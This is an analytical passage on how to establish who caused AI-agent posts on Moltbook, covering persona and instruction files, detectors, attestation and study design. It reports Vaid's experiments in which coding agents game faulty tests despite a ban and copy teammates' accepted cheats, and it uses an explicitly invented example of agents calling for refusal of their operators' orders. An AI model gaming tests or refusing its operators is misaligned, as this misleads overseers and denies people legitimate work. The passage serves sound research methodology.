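A post about machine consciousness could have several causes, even if an operator's log proves that a language model wrote it and that nobody asked for it. The operator may have written a persona file that invites such talk, or Moltbook's staff may have suggested the subject in an instruction file. The model may have learned to raise the subject in training, or the agent may have picked up the habit from other agents.

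Of the possible causes, only interaction with other agents supports a claim that the behaviour emerged from the group, meaning that the agents would not have produced it separately. Each cause leads to different predictions.

| Cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona file | Agents differ according to their files, and an agent changes when its operator edits the file | Agents with unrelated files behave alike |
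| Instruction file | Agents with many different operators change soon after fetching a new version | The same agents behave this way where they have no such file |
| Training | An agent shows the behaviour even when it runs alone with neutral instructions | Agents using the same model show it only in a group |
| Interaction | The behaviour depends on which agents' posts an agent has read | The agent behaves this way just as often alone |

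### Persona files and models

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, a study by a team at Columbia University, compared the effects of persona files and models. The team ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. A control agent used OpenClaw's default persona file and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the other twelve agents, four had different persona files, four had different models, and four had different operating rules.

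Persona files produced the widest range of behaviour. An agent called Oracle, whose file included an instruction to speak rarely, averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one called Explainer averaged 261. Among the agents with different models, averages ranged from 96 words (GPT 5.4) to 216 (Claude Opus 4.7). The team concluded that the persona file has the largest effect.

That ranking depends on the files the team wrote. They made the four personas as different as possible, and milder ones might have mattered less than a change of model. Each setting also had only one agent, so we can't tell how much two agents with identical files would differ by chance.

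Some operators let agents edit their own persona files, and these agents can copy in something they read on Moltbook. A behaviour that seems to come from the operator's file may therefore have started with another agent. The Columbia team prevented this by removing its agents' permission to edit the files. Anyone studying other people's agents should ask for every version of the file.

### Six changes to Moltbook's rules

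Instruction files are easier to study because Moltbook publishes them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 41 copies, dated from 30 January to 5 March, in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They identified six rule changes by comparing successive copies. They compared activity in the seven days before and after each change, although they had only four days of data after the last one.

| Date (2026) | Change | Measure | Before | After |
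|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | Comment timing | No visible effect | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Heartbeat interval cut from four hours to 30 minutes | Median wait for a first comment | 36 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in 24 hours | Actions on an agent's first day | 32.91 | 3.96 |
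| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in m/general | Crypto posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| About 1 March | Heartbeat file redesigned | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

They treat these rule changes as natural experiments, but the changes applied to every agent, so there was no control group. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a rule from the effects of anything else that happened that week.

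After the crypto ban, crypto posts in m/general fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Other posts must therefore have fallen by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500. If crypto posts had fallen by the same percentage, about 5,100 a day would have remained. The actual figure of 4,167 is only 18% lower, so the ban probably had a much smaller effect than the 83% fall suggests. The week before the ban also included 9 February, when accounts published 356,389 automated token commands, according to *MoltNet*. Crypto posts would probably have declined after that day even without a ban.

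### The limits on new agents

The 88% fall in new agents' first-day actions comes from comparing two different groups, the 24,478 agents that joined in the week before the limits and the 68,629 that joined in the week after. Many of the later group may have been scripts that joined to post token commands and never commented.

Almost all of the fall was in comments. New agents averaged 3.78 posts on their first day before the limits and 3.57 afterwards. Subtracting posts from all actions leaves about 29.1 comments before and 0.4 after. The new limit allowed 20 comments, so agents could have kept commenting under it. If new agents had been obeying the earlier limit of 100 a day, the new limit could have cut their average by at most four fifths, to about 5.8. It could have cut the average further if a few accounts had been ignoring the old limit and writing thousands of comments each.

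Comments on Moltbook surged to 2.2 million in a day in early February, but Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded fewer than 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February, when posting peaked. They attribute the fall to agents switching from discussion to mass posting. A change in data collection could also explain it, and they don't report checking whether their program was still saving the same share of comments. Comparing the saved comments with the comment counts in Moltbook's API would help to settle this.

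The limit on posts did not work as stated either, because new agents averaged 3.57 posts and the limit was three. Moltbook may not have enforced the limit. Or the researchers may have counted the first day from an agent's first action instead of its registration, and so could have included posts made after the 24-hour limit ended. If many new agents stopped at exactly three posts, that would suggest that Moltbook enforced the limit.

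### The heartbeat, the puzzle and the March redesign

After the heartbeat interval was shortened, the median wait for a first comment grew from 36 to 51 seconds, though a shorter interval should have reduced it. The share of posts with any comment also fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents produced new posts faster than they could comment on them. That may be right, but the following week included the token flood, which would have lowered the share of posts with comments regardless of the heartbeat interval.

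On 25 February, Moltbook introduced the puzzle and relaxed its rules on following at the same time. Daily posts rose by 160% in the next week, and the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The researchers partly attribute the extra spam to the looser following rules, but they can't separate the effects of the two changes with their data. It is also unclear when the checks began, because 60.3% of posts from the week before were marked as verified. Either Moltbook was checking posts before it described the puzzle in skill.md, or it labelled the older posts later.

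The March redesign included a sentence telling agents not to post "just because it's been a while". Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the 48% fall in daily posts directly to this sentence. But daily posts had surged after 25 February, and even after the fall they were still 45% higher than before the surge.

The date of the redesign is another problem. The paper places it around 1 March but splits the data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine captured the new file. If the earlier date is right, agents were already following the new instructions for several days of the "before" week. That week averaged nearly twice as many posts a day as the days after it.

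Moltbook's server logs could support a better test, because agents fetch the files at different times and the logs should show when each agent first received a new version. If agents changed their behaviour soon after their own downloads, and not all on the same date, a site-wide event would be an unlikely explanation.

### Instruction-driven and model-driven behaviour

Zerhoudi and colleagues use the six changes to sort behaviours by cause. They call a behaviour instruction-driven if it shifted when the files changed, as posting volume, spam and upvoting did, and model-driven if it persisted through all six changes. Their examples of model-driven behaviour are similar profiles, a flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and agents' absence from threads they started.

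Persistence is weak evidence that the model is the cause. None of the six changes told agents to write different profiles or flatter each other less, so those habits could have persisted whatever their cause. OpenClaw's default files could also have produced them. Comparing agents that use different models but the same files would be a more direct test.

The researchers found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. They attribute this to a checklist with no step for reading replies, but they also list it as model-driven. After the redesign made replying the top priority, the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. Four days may have been too short to show an effect, but this result does not support the checklist explanation.

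They conclude more generally that hard constraints change behaviour, while agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the heartbeat checklist. Their results are less consistent. The comment limit of 31 January was a hard constraint but had no visible effect. The redesigned checklist told agents to upvote everything they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly.

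A behaviour can also depend on both the instructions and the model. Every posting example in the archived files uses m/general, which may help explain why 63.4% of posts went there. In the Columbia experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 used only that community. With the same files and prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 used five communities and Qwen 3.6 Plus used six.

### "My human" and discussions of agent life

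In skill.md, Moltbook's staff suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with that day, ask for advice on a tricky problem or start a discussion about agent life. These became typical themes on the site. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) cites press descriptions of agents reflecting on their tasks, "my human" and the novelty of being observed.

Few posts followed the suggestions closely. Li matched 1.37% of posts to discussions of agent life, 0.76% to requests for advice and 0.33% to stories about helping a human. Yet the "my human" theme appeared in 17.2% of content before the February shutdown, so the wording seems to have spread much further than the suggested topic. Posts that followed the suggestions averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other posts, which may have made them look more common than they were.

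The similarity between "your human" in skill.md and the agents' phrase "my human" is good evidence that the file influenced them, but "my human" is also a natural phrase for agents to use with each other. A researcher could test this by giving half of a group of agents a copy of skill.md that replaces "your human" with "your operator". If that half used "my human" much less often than the other half, the file would be a cause.

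OpenClaw's default files may also encourage agents to discuss their own nature. Lewis reports that the default persona file opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." This may prompt an agent to reflect on itself even if its operator writes no persona. Lewis consulted the file between April and July, so the wording may have been different in January.

Anyone who attributes a post to an instruction file such as skill.md needs the version that the agent had when it wrote the post. Lewis, who consulted skill.md in April and July, writes that Moltbook did not specifically encourage reflection. Li, who studied the site in February, counted discussions of agent life among its suggestions.

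### Fiction and forum talk from training

Ethan Mollick and Jeremy Kahn offered versions of another explanation, that agents replay fiction and forum talk from their training data. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* raises the related possibility that Moltbook is largely a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, which looks like social media but has little sustained exchange.

If training is the cause, an agent should produce these themes without learning them from other agents. Lewis describes a case that fits this prediction. In July 2024, Lewis created a bot on Butterflies, a social media app for bots, and designed it to apply existentialist philosophy to itself. Within hours, the bot was playing a malevolent AI that wanted to destroy cities with drones. Other bots had replied to it, but it did not use their replies, so they probably did not supply the plot. However, this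 is only one bot, and Lewis had asked it to reflect on its own existence.

Lewis nevertheless doubts that training explains the reflective posts on Moltbook. OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025, and Lewis found no sign that developers had retrained the main models on text about Moltbook before 5 February. Agents that accurately described Moltbook must therefore have got their facts from their files or from the site. This is a good argument about the facts, but the reflective tone could still have come from training. A model trained on many stories about robots wondering what they are can write similar posts about being an agent on Moltbook.

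Lewis also argues that OpenClaw's files are a likelier source of the agents' contemplative tone, because people who discuss philosophy online mostly argue. Lewis did not measure the tone of either group. Developers train models to be agreeable, which could make the agents less argumentative whatever their persona files contain.

Agents' training and circumstances can both contribute to a theme in what they post. The Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after every part has been replaced, appears in 858 of the posts and comments Lewis searched. Models learned the puzzle in training, and it is relevant to OpenClaw agents because they rebuild their identity from files each session.

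### Whether agents change through contact

If agents influence each other, their writing should change after contact. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, using the same dataset as Lewis, which covers Moltbook's first twelve days. (Neither Li wrote *The Moltbook Illusion*.) They used software to score how similar posts were in meaning.

One study took agents with at least ten posts and compared the earlier half of each agent's posts with the later half. The content changed only modestly, and the most active agents changed least. Agents did not move in a common direction or towards the site's average.

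Next, they tested whether agents learn from votes. They divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and identified the top and bottom 30% by score in each group. They measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved closer to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. As a control, they shuffled the scores within each group and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were nearly identical, so votes had no visible effect on what agents wrote about.

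Commenting had no visible effect on an agent's later posts either. The researchers took 20 of an agent's posts from before it commented on another agent's post and 20 from afterwards, then measured whether the later ones were more similar to the post it had commented on. The average change was close to zero, about the same as for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

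The controls make these results stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the tests could miss some kinds of influence. Comparing 20 posts on each side requires accounts that posted at least 40 times in twelve days, and many of those may be scripts that ignore what others write. An agent whose posts all have the same score has no feedback to learn from. Agents may also have read the random posts without commenting on them. An average over 20 posts can also hide that an agent adopted a single idea.

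Lewis found a possible example of such an idea in the same dataset. AI-Noon, an agent serving a Muslim household in Singapore, explained *isnad*, the chain of narrators that scholars use to judge whether a saying attributed to Muhammad is authentic. Within hours, eudaemon_0 had adopted some of AI-Noon's religious vocabulary, and it later applied isnad to checking where agents' software came from. Another agent, Kindred_Stardust, credited eudaemon_0's post when it asked how to verify its own memory files. Other accounts used the word in 4,618 posts and comments.

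An unusual term that can be traced from one agent to another is better evidence of influence than a common theme such as consciousness. However, 69% of the posts and comments using the term in this case named neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0, and a few busy accounts could have written many of them. The spread of a word also doesn't show that agents began checking software differently. The case involves more than one cause. AI-Noon's configuration included Sufi traditions, so a human probably supplied the religious background, and contact between agents then spread the vocabulary.

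### Responses to upvotes and hostile replies

For about 45,000 agents, *MoltNet* calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share averaged about 60% for agents with the most karma, Moltbook's running total of approval, and about 35% for those with less. The researchers interpreted the high shares as evidence that being rewarded with upvotes makes agents post more.

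Much of this pattern could occur by chance. If an agent has n posts and each is equally likely to be the most upvoted, the expected share of posts that come after it is:

(n − 1) / 2n

This gives 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten and almost 50% for one with a hundred. Agents with little karma often have few posts, so a share of 35% is unsurprising. A share of 60% could result if agents' early posts tended to get the most votes, for example because those posts had more time to collect votes. A better test would compare each agent's posting rate just before and after a popular post with the rates of similar agents that had no popular post at that time.

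The researchers also compared agents' posts with their descriptions of themselves. For 71% of 9,214 agents, posts were less similar to the description after the agent's most upvoted post than before it. But similarity also fell over agents' first seven days in a comparison that ignored votes. An agent that began by introducing itself would show this decline, as would one that later joined the token flood.

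Agents rarely escalated hostility. Most hostile comments received no reply, and most of the replies they did receive were neutral. Still, 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. After a hostile first comment, 25.9% of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. The researchers call this contagion, but a divisive subject could also provoke several agents independently.

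*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) tested a similar pattern on Moltbook by randomly shuffling the positive, neutral and negative labels among replies. Negative posts or comments were followed by negative replies 10.11 percentage points more often in the real data than in the shuffled data. Replies were therefore related to what they answered, but a relevant reply to bad news may be negative even if no mood has spread. Shuffling labels only among replies on the same subject would be a stricter test of whether mood spreads.

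### Controls for a claim of emergence

The simplest control is to run the same agent alone, with the same model and persona file. It needs to do as much work alone as it would in a group, because a model may change its output just by repeatedly processing its own text. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) includes such a control. In each round, a solitary agent reasons about the task, reconsiders, reflects on its choice and stores a memory, but receives no messages. In other conditions, agents receive instructions without contact, or neither.

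Shuffling replies tests whether a behaviour depends on what other agents answer. The agent still posts, but the replies it receives come from unrelated conversations. If the behaviour appears just as often, it doesn't depend on a real exchange, and reading any forum text may be enough to cause it. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) describes a related control that keeps the information the same but changes the social signals attached to its source. For example, a researcher could show a well-known agent's argument under an unknown name.

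A researcher can test the platform's influence by removing the suggested topics and social advice from the instruction file while keeping the technical commands agents need to post. If the agents then stopped discussing agent life, the platform's suggestions would have been necessary for those discussions. If they continued, the researcher would still need to run each agent alone to find out whether the group mattered.

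Repeating the experiment in separate copies of the site can also reveal the effect of interaction. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) uses this design and also includes agents that choose independently. If every copy produced a lobster religion, the most likely cause would be the shared models or instructions. If the copies consistently developed different religions, and agents within each copy agreed with each other far more than agents running alone did, interaction would probably have shaped the result.

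Suppose 30% of agents in a group promote a religion. If 28% also do so alone, the group has little effect. But if the rate falls to 2% when agents are alone and 4% when replies are shuffled, and stays at 29% without the platform's suggestions, that is strong evidence that the behaviour emerged from the agents' exchanges.

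## Getting stronger evidence about who acted

Moltbook doesn't publish what operators told their agents, but operators, model companies and the platform itself hold records that can reveal some of it.

### Records behind a post

The table ranks five sources by how much they can prove about who decided what a post would say, with the strongest first.

| Source | Who holds it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
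|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's records | The company that runs the model | The text the model received and generated, with times | They omit anything a person typed by hand or another company's model wrote |
| Complete agent log | The operator | The same text, plus the agent's commands and discarded drafts | The operator can edit or delete entries |
| Persona files and prompts | The operator | The agent's instructions | The operator can hand over a later version or leave some files out |
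| Platform server records | Moltbook | Which key sent the post, when, and any later changes | An intruder may have used the key, and nothing shows how the text came about |
| Operator's statement | The operator | What the operator is willing to claim | The operator may lie, exaggerate or forget |

The ranking would change for other questions. Server records prove little about authorship, but they are the best evidence of when a post appeared and whether anyone altered it, because operators can't edit them.

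The provider usually has less reason than the operator to falsify a record, and its records cover most of what matters, including the persona file and the operator's messages. If an operator dictated a post, the text would appear in the operator's message before the model's output. If the published text appears nowhere in the provider's records, a person may have typed it, or the agent may have used a different model.

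Some operators run a model on their own computer, in which case no provider has records. Providers may delete old records, so it helps to ask early. They generally won't give a customer's data to a stranger without that customer's consent or a legal order, so a journalist usually has to ask the operator to request the records.

An agent log is useful only if it is complete. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* lists eight files that define an OpenClaw agent, including one about its user and one for its memories. Someone who asks only for SOUL.md could miss an instruction in any of the other seven.

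Old instructions can also disappear from what the model receives. When a session becomes too long, OpenClaw replaces its older content with a summary. Suppose an operator asks an agent to invent a religion on Monday, and by Friday the summary mentions the religion only as a current project. The model's input for Friday's post would then not include the request, even though a person chose the subject. A checker therefore needs the whole session, not just the entry for one post.

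Logs may include reasoning that the model wrote before it acted, but this isn't a reliable explanation of the behaviour. Vaid (2026) warns in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that written reasoning can leave out the real causes. An agent that writes "I have decided to found a church" may still be following its persona file.

A log is much harder to fake if it has to match records that someone else holds. A checker can choose several posts at random, ask the operator for the log entries for them, and compare the text and times in those entries with the provider's records and the published posts.

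Agents often read their owners' email and files, so a complete log can contain passwords, or messages from people who never agreed to share them. The operator has good reason to remove such material, but could also remove an incriminating instruction. One solution is for an independent person to read the full log in confidence and report only what the operator told the agent about the post.

### Leaked data

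The private messages and email addresses in Moltbook's exposed database could help identify who ran an account. But outsiders could also edit the database, so a leaked copy may contain text that an intruder altered. Whoever passed the copy on could have altered it too.

Laws on leaked data differ between countries. Logging in with someone else's key can be a crime even if the owner published the key by mistake, and storing leaked messages can break privacy law. Journalists sometimes have legal protection when they publish leaked material in the public interest, while university researchers usually need approval from an ethics board. It is safer to get the same information from the operator or Moltbook.

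Researchers can also collect sensitive data by accident, since agents sometimes post credentials in public. 10a Labs kept any such data for research only and destroyed it at the end of the project.

### Moltbook's puzzle for keeping humans out

Moltbook's puzzle is a lobster-themed arithmetic problem in garbled text, meant to be easy for a language model and hard for a person. According to *Behavioral Determinants*, the agent has five minutes to answer, and Moltbook suspends accounts that fail ten times.

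According to a copy of Moltbook's skill.md on skills.cat, the agent first sends its finished post, and Moltbook may then reply with a puzzle. The post stays hidden until the agent solves the puzzle, although "trusted agents" and administrators are exempt.

The text of the post therefore exists before the puzzle arrives, so a correct answer can't show who wrote the post. A person could write it and have a model solve the puzzle, and 10a Labs notes that people can also get past the puzzle by hand. Passing shows at most that a language model was available.

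Xu and Li (2026) designed a more careful test of this kind in *Proof-of-Agentness*. Their software invents a few facts, such as names and quantities, and inserts them into a long story. It calculates the answer to a question directly from those facts, while the visitor has to read the story to find it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge.

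Xu and Li claim only that a correct answer is evidence of "language model participation", and even that holds only if simple scripts can't solve the questions. They want to stop scripts from flooding a site with free requests, and a puzzle can help with that even if it gives no evidence of who wrote a post.

Some websites ask agents to sign their requests with a registered key. Xu and Li point out that a script can also use such a key, so a valid signature identifies the sender but doesn't show that a model took part.

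### Signed logs and secure hardware

A digital signature is a code calculated from a text and a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the text hasn't changed since the key's holder signed it. If an agent's software signed each log entry, a reader could detect later edits. But an operator who holds the secret key can sign a false entry or keep a conversation out of the log.

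A signature from the model provider would be stronger evidence because the operator couldn't forge it. It would have to cover the model's input as well as its output. Otherwise, a post that the operator dictated and the model repeated would carry a valid signature.

Secure hardware can also keep the operator away from the account. On 29 October 2024, a date given in Phala's *Truth of AI Agent*, developers from the AI company Nous Research and the Flashbots project Teleport launched an agent called TEE_HEE on X. They ran it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer in which even the machine's owner can't read or change a running program. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes the procedure:

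1. The developers gave the program an email account, and the program replaced the password with one that it generated inside the protected environment.
2. The program also changed the X account's password. It linked the account to that email address and removed phone numbers, connected apps and other open sessions.
3. The hardware issued a signed certificate with the X account's name and a hash of the software. A hash is a short code calculated from data that changes if the data changes.
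4. The program posted to X every 30 minutes.

This process is called remote attestation. A reader can build the program from the published source code, calculate its hash and compare it with the hash in the certificate. If they match and the hardware is secure, that program took control of the account, and the developers could not post from it.

Nous Research acknowledges that the guarantee had limits. The program sent its requests to a language model through an outside service, OpenRouter, which readers had to trust to handle them faithfully. The developers could switch the machine off. After seven days, the program released the account's login details to the developers, so the certificate is not evidence of who controlled later posts.

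Nous Research overclaims when it calls an agent "truly autonomous" on this basis. A program that published a post from a human-written list every 30 minutes could obtain the same kind of certificate, and readers would discover the list only by inspecting the code. If the persona file is part of the certified software, the certificate shows that nobody changed the file, but not who wrote it or why.

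On Moltbook, similar hardware could rule out typed and dictated posts if the program accepted no messages from its operator. Readers would still need to see the persona file to know whether the operator had chosen the subject. The hardware also wouldn't have stopped outsiders from rewriting posts through the open database.

### Recognising agents from clicks, keystrokes and timing

Several research teams have tried to recognise agents from how they use ordinary websites. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded how agents and students typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, added the timing and technical details of each request. Xu and Li tested similar signals. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, assumed that the visitor was an agent and tried to identify its model.

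Some of the results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a detector's identifications that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Study | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents with 1,000 sessions each, and 56 students, on flight-booking, shopping and forum pages | F1 of 0.9994 from behaviour, 0.82 from browser details |
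| Kang and colleagues | Six agents with 30 sessions each, 30 people and three web crawlers, on a test site | 100% accuracy from behaviour, 85.7% from request timing |
| Xu and Li | Three agent and six bot set-ups, and 12 people, with 720 visits in all for shopping tasks | 95.8% average accuracy |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models running in the same agent software, on Wikipedia and Amazon | F1 of up to 0.96 for identifying the model |

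In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, three of the agents pasted text into forms, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keystrokes. People typed much more slowly and less evenly. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents that the researchers' classifier recognised.

These scores would probably be lower on the open web, where a detector has to deal with agents that weren't in its training data. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on one kind of agent software and tested it on another, its accuracy at naming the model fell almost to chance. It was also poor at flagging models it hadn't been trained on. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was included in the training data, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as new on three of the four sets of tasks.

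The results are even harder to apply to Moltbook, because the most accurate detectors use a script on the page to record clicks and keystrokes. Moltbook's agents send their posts straight to the API and produce neither. Moltbook could still record when requests arrive and how the software formats them. In Kang and colleagues' study, however, timing alone identified human visitors poorly, with an F1 of 0.54, the lowest for any type of visitor.

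Even a perfect detector of agent software wouldn't show whether a human had told the agent to act. Kang and colleagues gave every agent the same prompt, telling it to visit seven pages in a fixed sequence and do something on each. Their classifier correctly labelled those visits as the work of agents, although a person had requested all of them. In Wang and colleagues' forum task, agents wrote a reply because the researchers had asked for one. If that reply appeared on Moltbook, an agent would have posted it without having decided to.

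### A study to measure how often detectors are wrong

Researchers lack posts whose origin they know for certain, but they could create some by running accounts at each of the five levels of human involvement.

The Columbia team's experiment with thirteen agents came close to this, but a timer started every session, so there were no typed or dictated posts for comparison. All thirteen agents also ran on one rented server, so we can't tell from the data how a detector would classify an agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night.

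A workable study could recruit 100 volunteers and give each of them five accounts, one for each level, for a total of 500. Over two weeks, the accounts would aim for about ten posts each:

1. Before the study starts, the researchers publish their definition of a human-directed account, the detectors they will test and the cutoffs they will use. Here, an account counts as human-directed if a person chose the subject of its posts.
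2. They assign models and types of computer at random, so that a detector can't succeed merely by recognising a laptop.
3. Software records every prompt, file version, model input, discarded draft and deleted post.
4. The people running the detectors see only what the public could see, without any labels that identify the study. They submit their verdicts before they learn the answers.
5. The researchers calculate how often each detector flagged accounts at each level.

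Researchers couldn't order the agents in the least directed groups to post more, because that would change the level of direction being tested. Instead, they would report how many accounts posted too rarely for a detector to judge.

With n independent accounts, the 95% margin of error for a proportion p is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a detector flags 80 of the 100 typed accounts, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 percentage points. If it flags half of them, the margin is about 10 points.

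Sensitivity uses the 300 accounts at the three levels where a person chose the subject, and specificity uses the other 200. Each volunteer runs several accounts, so the accounts are not fully independent. If accounts run by the same volunteer have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 provide as much information as about 188 independent accounts, and the 200 as much as about 154. A sensitivity of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 6 points, and a specificity of 60% a margin of about 8.

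These margins are small enough to show whether a detector works, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about the whole site. Li flagged 54.8% of accounts as human-directed. After correcting for detector errors with those two rates, the estimate is 37%, give or take about 14 points. Halving the margins for sensitivity and specificity would take about 400 volunteers. The estimate also assumes that the three human-directed levels are equally common on Moltbook, so the researchers should publish a separate rate for each level.

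Typing posts by hand breaks Moltbook's rules, so the researchers would need the company's permission or a private copy of the site. On the public site, each profile should state that the account belongs to a study, without revealing its level. An ethics board should review the plan, and the volunteers should consent to the recording. The accounts shouldn't promote products, post prompt injections or try to go viral.

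The number of posts matters too, because other people pay for the tokens their agents use to read them. Five thousand posts over two weeks is about 360 a day, or 2% of Moltbook's daily total in early March.

Volunteers who agree to have everything recorded may behave differently from marketers and scammers, so the measured error rates would apply best to ordinary operators. Researchers would also have to repeat the study when models or instruction files changed.

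### Controlled populations of agents

Researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty about operators by building a population of agents and writing all the instructions themselves. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) did this to study how agents come to agree on a name.

The experiments usually had 24 agents, paired at random. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five rounds and didn't know that they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

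Some letters won more often than others, even when agents showed no clear preference in their first choice. The researchers call this collective bias and attribute it to the agents' interactions. In one test, an agent with a certain history chose M 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped M and Q throughout that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The model therefore treated the letters differently, but only once it had a history, so testing an agent alone with an empty memory would have missed the difference.

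Critics argued that models might have learned such behaviour from their training data, and that it is trivial for a model to repeat a word that has just earned points. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered that they were studying how a group behaves in an established coordination game, not whether conventions emerge under arbitrary conditions, and that the objection overlooks the collective bias they found. Their experiment is good evidence that agents rewarded for matching can reach a shared convention. It is much weaker evidence about Moltbook, where nobody gives agents points for using the same word.

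Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating spreads among coding agents, recording the plan and predictions before collecting the data. Each programming problem included a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions banned tricks for passing it, so an agent could submit an honest solution that failed, report the fault, or cheat.

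In the first round, 33% of agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone, although none had yet seen a teammate's work. Vaid found that the difference came from a sentence in the team instructions rather than from being in a group. The sentence said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't receive it.

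Vaid describes the first cheats as emerging "spontaneously". That is true in that nobody asked for them, but one line of the agents' instructions made them far more common. An observer on Moltbook who didn't have the instructions could easily have missed that line's effect.

Vaid also used this control to test what made agents copy each other. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The cheat was identical in both cases, so the added line caused the difference.

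Vaid then placed a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is less controlled than the one with the audit, because Vaid chose where to put the first cheater but not where later ones appeared. When the same networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

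Vaid reached the total of 20,111 agents by counting an agent again in each round of an experiment. Counting each agent once in the two largest multi-round experiments reduces the total to about 12,400. Most of the agents also used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the results don't describe AI agents in general.

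Researchers who control a population of agents know every instruction the agents receive, can change one thing at a time and can repeat the experiment. But they lose much of what makes Moltbook unusual, including thousands of operators with different aims, agents with long histories, and people who intervene when a post becomes popular. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* also cautions that the models' own biases may make simulated debates less realistic.

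The Columbia experiment falls between the two approaches. The researchers knew their own agents' instructions, but on Moltbook those agents met other people's agents, whose instructions the researchers did not know.

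## Assessing and reporting a claim from start to finish

Few journalists have time to build a population of agents, and most start with a screenshot and a number. Suppose a website reports that "thousands of agents are organising to refuse their owners' orders". Its evidence is a screenshot of one Moltbook post and a keyword search that matched 6,000 posts in a week. The claim and all the numbers here and in the check that follows are invented.

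### Checking the invented claim

The checker first separates what the headline implies about existence, authorship, prevalence, cause and generalisation, and also defines two of its terms. A post counts as a call for refusal if it urges agents to disobey ordinary requests from their own operators. Agents count as organising if they agree on a joint action.

The checker finds the post on Moltbook under the account name in the screenshot and archives it. The post's first line, "Union meeting, day 12", is missing from the screenshot. The account has written as a trade-union organiser since it joined, so its persona file may have set that role.

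Next, two people read 200 of the 6,000 matches, chosen at random. Of these, 80 are calls for refusal. Most of the others joke about chores or mention turning down a stranger's request. The search's precision, the share of its matches that are correct, is therefore 40%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or 6.8 percentage points, so about 2,000 to 2,800 of the 6,000 posts fit the definition.

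Precision this low is realistic. Cha and Kim found that their keyword lists for news events were right only 50–60% of the time at best, so they had a language model check each match. *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues, 2026) looked for Moltbook threads in which a commenter asked the original poster to respond. Keywords flagged 76.4% of 4,434 threads, while a language model flagged 12.7%. The model saw at most twelve comments per thread, but the median thread had eight, so that limit can't explain most of the gap.

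The search could also have missed calls for refusal that use other words. Suppose the site had 134,000 other posts that week, and the readers find no calls for refusal in a sample of 1,000. The true share could still be 0.3%, because a sample of that size would then contain none about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). At that share, the search would have missed about 400 posts.

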